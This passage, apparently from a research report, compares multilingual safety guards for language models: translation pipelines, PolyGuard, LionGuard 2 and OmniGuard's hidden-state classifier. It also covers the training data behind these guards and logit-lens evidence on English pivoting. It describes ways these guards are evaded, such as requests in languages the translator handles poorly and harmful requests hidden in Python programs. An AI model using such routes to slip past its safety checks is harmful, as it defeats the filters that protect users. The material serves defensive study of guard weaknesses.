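The effect also depends on the language. *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy* (2024) tested models on verifying claims. Translating first raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 5% to 21% in the Kartvelian languages, the family that includes Georgian, but lowered it from 26.5% to 23.5% in another group of languages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) concludes that advanced models do better working directly in well-resourced languages. The in-line arrangement is therefore likely to reduce quality for users more as target models improve.

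### Who waits and who gets blocked

Most of the checks can run at the same time. A second guard can start on the original text while the translator is still working. Once the translation is ready, the quality estimator and the English guard can both process it, so the user waits only for the slower of the two, though the operator pays for the extra computing.

In the side-branch arrangement, the target model can start writing immediately while the system withholds the answer until the checks finish, so the user may notice no delay. An in-line target model has to wait for the translation. If translating takes 0.4 seconds, every non-English user waits that much longer for the model to start, plus the time to translate the answer back. English speakers avoid both delays unless the operator translates every message.

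False positives and holds are also spread unevenly across languages. A quality check holds more messages in languages that the translator handles badly, and a translator that adds toxic words can get a harmless message blocked. Users of some languages may already be at a disadvantage before these errors occur. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that the burden safety training places on users varies across six languages, by more than the small differences in the quality of its test translations could plausibly explain.

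An operator can set a separate quality threshold for each language so that the same share of harmless messages is held everywhere. But where translation is poor, this lets more doubtful translations through. In a side-branch pipeline, messages with doubtful translations are the most likely to contain a request that only the target model can interpret.

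## Do guards that read every language directly avoid dependence on English?

An operator can also drop the translator and use a native multilingual guard, which classifies each message in its original language. Another option is a small classifier attached to the target model that uses the model's internal activations. Neither needs an English version of the message, but training them often involves translation from English.

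### Guards trained on many languages

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. It labels a prompt and the model's response, if there is one, as harmful or harmless. It also classifies the kinds of harm and whether the response is a refusal. On the researchers' own test of 29,000 examples, the best version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 out of 100 on prompts and 74.1 on responses. Llama Guard 3, the strongest older guard in the comparison, scored 68.0 and 65.7.

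On datasets from other teams, the same version did worse outside English:

| Dataset | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The large drop on XSafety may be partly due to the dataset itself, because ten of the eleven guards in the comparison lost at least 20 points on it.

PolyGuard also missed a lot of toxic text in some collections of social media posts. It flagged 46% of the toxic tweets in Thai, one of its 17 languages, and 65% of the toxic posts in Ukrainian, which it doesn't cover. In an English collection, it flagged 85%. The collections may define toxicity differently, so language may not explain all of these gaps.

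*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard from ServiceNow, whose help-desk software has long translated queries into English. The guard separately checks whether a text is unsafe and whether it is an attempt to manipulate a model. On English benchmarks, it caught 89% of the unsafe texts and 92% of the manipulation attempts, with a false positive rate of 11% on each. Llama Guard 3 caught 68% and 37%, with fewer false positives.

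The researchers then machine-translated the benchmarks into eight languages and regional variants. They report results largely comparable to those in English, with a slight drop in Japanese. All eight are widely used, and most are European, so the test provides little evidence about the low-resource languages where a translating guard struggles.

LionGuard 2 has a narrower purpose. Tan, Chua and colleagues built it for Singapore's government, which uses it on internal systems (*LIONGUARD 2*, 2025). An OpenAI model first turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A classifier with only 0.85 million parameters, which takes under two minutes to retrain, then judges the embedding.

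On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil. Its Chinese and Malay scores were 87.8 and 78.4, though the two are swapped between two tables in the paper. A guard that flagged every text would score about 87 on this benchmark, so even the best of these scores should be checked for false positives.

Tan and colleagues also tested LionGuard 2 on text with random misspellings and changes of case and punctuation. Its Singlish F1 fell by only 1.5 points, while OpenAI's moderation service lost 11.8. For a second test, native speakers wrote 391 cases designed to expose weaknesses. LionGuard 2 beat the next-best guard by 2.4% in Chinese and 8.3% in Malay, but its Tamil results were only moderate. Neither test included an attacker who kept adjusting a message in response to the guard's verdicts.

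Newer guards have raised the scores, mostly on English tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, higher than open guards with up to 27 billion. For other languages, *SingGuard* has an F1 of 89.4 on RTP-LX. One setting of Qwen3Guard scores 52.0 on that test, down from 84.1 on PolyGuard's. Guards that supervise an AI agent's actions are further behind. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) finds that every guard it surveys was trained or evaluated on English benchmarks, and that no developer reports how the language of the user's request affects the verdict.

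None of these comparisons includes a pipeline that translates first, so they don't update Bell and colleagues' results comparing translation with direct classification.

### Classifying the target model's internal state

A separate guard can misinterpret a message that the target model interprets correctly, however many languages the guard supports. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *OMNIGUARD* by building a harm classifier on the target model's own hidden states.

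They first had to find a layer where the hidden state depends mainly on what a sentence means and little on its language. They gave Llama 3.3 70B English sentences and their translations, and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence. For every layer they then calculated a score:

U-Score = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the state for English sentence i, lᵢ is the state for its translation, and lⱼ is the state for the translation of another sentence. If true pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. Subtracting the mismatched average matters because a layer could produce similar states for all sentences, whatever they mean.

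The score peaked at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network classifier on that layer's states, leaving Llama unchanged. The classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy across four toxicity datasets, compared with 59.1% to 68.3% using three other layers.

The advantage over a translator is easiest to see in the formula for the risk. Suppose the classifier recovers the harmful sense whenever the target model does, and flags a share d of the requests it recovers. The translator's success rate t disappears, leaving

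P(success) = m(1 − d)(1 − r)

In the invented language that the model handles much better than the translator, attacks succeed 4% of the time instead of 40% if m = 0.8, d = 0.95 and there are no refusals. If d = 0.86, roughly OmniGuard's average accuracy over 53 natural languages, they succeed 11% of the time. As with a translator, the defense is stronger if the classifier fails on the same requests as the target model.

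The assumption won't always hold, because the model may decode a disguised request only while it generates the answer, after the classifier has run. Python programs that hid harmful requests initially reduced OmniGuard's accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% after training on fewer than five examples, which helps operators who have already noticed the attack.

This method also requires access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model and the developer of a closed one both have that access, but a customer who uses a closed model through an online service doesn't.

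### How large is OmniGuard's lead?

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard improves accuracy by 11.57% over the strongest multilingual baseline. This appears to be the average gap, in percentage points, between OmniGuard and PolyGuard over 13 datasets:

| Guard | Six multilingual datasets | Seven translated datasets | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 86.4% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.6% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
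| PolyGuard | 83.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |

PolyGuard was the strongest baseline on the first six datasets, but Aegis-Defensive was stronger over all 13. The gain over Aegis-Defensive is about five points. The translated datasets also include 20 ciphers and many languages that PolyGuard was never trained on.

The choice of datasets matters even more. One baseline that flagged almost nothing scored below 1% on nine of the 13, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. A guard that flagged everything would score nearly 100% on them. The other four mix harmful and harmless text, and PolyGuard was one to three points more accurate than OmniGuard on all four. OmniGuard's lead therefore comes entirely from datasets with too few harmless prompts to measure false positives.

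OmniGuard's speed is a clearer advantage. It took 0.04 seconds on a benchmark that took the fastest separate guard 4.85 seconds, because the target model had already done most of the computation.

### Newer work on latent states

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a similar classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. It had an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. WildGuard, a separate model with more than 500 times as many parameters, scored 84.4 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on AEGIS 2.0. The classifier ran in under a millisecond.

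The 99.1 is less impressive than it sounds, because Khatri and colleagues used only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, not its adversarial ones. They argue that an outsider can't easily counter a classifier that uses a model's internal states, but they list adversarial robustness as future work. They also didn't test other languages. Their classifier uses the last layer. When Verma and colleagues compared four layers across languages, the last layer gave the worst results, though on a different model.

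The layer where languages share the most features may not be the best one for detecting harm. In the models examined in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), safety signals are strongest in late layers, while sharing peaks in the middle layers, at least in Llama and Gemma. In the late layers, the safety features for English overlap least with those for other languages.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested directly whether a classifier trained only on English states works in nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. In the hard version, they used similar wording, as when someone asks how to kill a weed. These are the average AUC scores for Qwen2.5 7B, where 0.5 is guessing:

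| Languages | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Three high-resource | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Three mid-resource | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Three low-resource | 0.989 | 0.713 |

The lowest score among the low-resource languages on the hard comparison was 0.56. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. Aziz and colleagues (2026) had concluded from easy comparisons that the representation of harm survives in low-resource languages, but Balani and Panda argue that such comparisons can't establish this. Balani and Panda's result is closer to that of Oppong and colleagues, who found that small models keep very little of the English refusal direction in African languages.

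Bad translations could have caused some of the decline, because a small translation model produced all the non-English prompts. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English. The back-translations from three languages were about equally accurate, yet AUC for those languages fell by between 0.02 and 0.21. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although back-translation can miss softened wording. Balani and Panda also confuse the safe and unsafe halves of their hard dataset in one passage, so the experiment is worth repeating.

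OmniGuard has an advantage here because Verma and colleagues trained it on many languages and used a much larger model, but they didn't report results on hard comparisons of this kind.

### Translation moves into the training data

Removing the translator from the running system doesn't remove it from the system's history:

| Guard | Training data | Tests outside English |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 1.47 million examples translated from an English dataset, 0.43 million from real conversations | Translated English prompts and other teams' datasets |
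| AprielGuard | Text generated by language models | Machine-translated English benchmarks |
| LionGuard 2 | Singaporean comments and English datasets, with no machine translations | Singaporean benchmarks, some translated from Singlish |
| OmniGuard | 2,800 English examples, machine-translated | Multilingual datasets and machine-translated English benchmarks |

*HaloGuard 1.0* also describes translating English examples to create its multilingual ones. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Llama Guard 4 was trained on a mix of translated and expert-written examples.

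For PolyGuard, language models and English classifiers labelled the English examples, and each translation kept the label of its original. If a translation loses the harmful meaning, the guard learns to label a harmless text unsafe. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o check a sample of output from the translators they used. It rated 77% of the German prompts entirely correct but only 36% of the German responses, although most of the others had few errors.

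When people labeled the safety of English texts and their translations in 16 languages, the majority labels for the two versions agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators saw both versions together, so the English could have helped them interpret a vague translation. They agreed with one another much less about which texts were harmful, at 0.46.

An experiment with different training data shows how translated tests can mislead. These are the results for the best PolyGuard model:

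| Training data | F1, PolyGuard's translated test | F1, other multilingual tests | Unsafe texts flagged, third group of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

Training on the translated examples gave a 20-point advantage on a test made from the same English dataset. On the other tests, training on the real conversations worked as well or better, with less than a third as many examples. Kumar and colleagues point out that these other tests resemble the real conversations, which favours that data somewhat. Still, a developer who had only the translated test would conclude that real conversations were poor training data.

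When Tan and colleagues added local comments translated into Malay and Tamil by GPT-4o mini to LionGuard 2's training data, its F1 score fell, so they removed the translations. After reading them, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had made the comments less toxic or missed their context. The final training data had no separate Chinese, Malay or Tamil texts, only the words from those languages that Singaporeans mix into Singlish. The classifier relied on OpenAI's embeddings to apply what it had learned to the other languages.

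LionGuard 2 therefore depends less on translation but more on another company's model. With five other embedding models, the same method scored between 44.6 and 64.2 in Singlish, and with one of them it scored 3.8 in Tamil.

Translation also limits which languages a guard can cover. Kumar and colleagues say they couldn't extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because the multilingual models for those languages aren't good enough. Guards built this way are therefore unavailable in many of the languages where translate-then-moderate pipelines are weakest.

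### Whose idea of harm?

Even a perfect translation keeps the original dataset's definition of harm. PolyGuard uses the categories of MLCommons, an industry group, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover every harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* starts from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories and generates examples for each. Putting those examples into 46 languages varies the wording but can't add an insult or taboo that the policy doesn't mention.

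LionGuard 2 performed much better with local training data. It averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. The English datasets also differ from the comments in style and labelling, so different ideas of harm explain only part of the gap.

*BabelSafe* (2026) presents BabelGuard-7B, a multilingual guard that accepts an operator's own safety rules and explains how a text breaks them. An operator in Myanmar could write a rule about "kalar", the word in the Burmese post that Facebook mistranslated. The guard would still have to distinguish the slur from the word's harmless sense.

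### Do models convert other languages into English internally?

A classifier that reads the target model's hidden states may still depend on an English pivot if the model itself converts Spanish into something like English before working out an answer.

Researchers usually investigate this with a tool called the logit lens, which *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) explains. A model ends its calculation by multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

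scores at layer ℓ = U hₗ

The highest-scoring tokens suggest which words the model would produce if it stopped there. If "weeds" scores high halfway through the model's processing of the gardener's Spanish question, the intermediate state resembles an English word even though the input and output are both Spanish.

On one reading, this means that models work in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises Wendler and colleagues (2024) as showing that Llama 2 reasons through English in its intermediate layers, and cites two later studies in support. On the other reading, the intermediate layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language. Verma and colleagues also cite Wendler and colleagues, but as evidence for representations that are similar across languages, which OmniGuard is based on.

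Both readings can fit the same measurements. The logit lens expresses every internal state as tokens, so if a model was trained on far more English than Spanish, the token nearest to a shared concept may simply be the English one. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines this possibility using translation tasks in which English is neither the source nor the target. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) treats logit lens results as suggestive rather than causal.

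Training also seems to affect how English-like a model's intermediate states are. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared three models on tasks that included Japanese ones, and found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the calculation followed much the same steps in every language, but that the internal states for high-resource languages were more similar to those for English.

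Even if the model does pivot through English internally, this is less dangerous than putting a translator in front of a guard. A translator produces one English sentence, and the guard loses whatever that sentence leaves out. A hidden state can resemble the one for "weeds" and still carry information about the Spanish wording. The target model also uses that state to produce its answer. If a gardener in Buenos Aires asks about "yuyos" and the model represents the word as medicinal herbs, the classifier receives the wrong meaning, but the gardener also gets advice on growing herbs.
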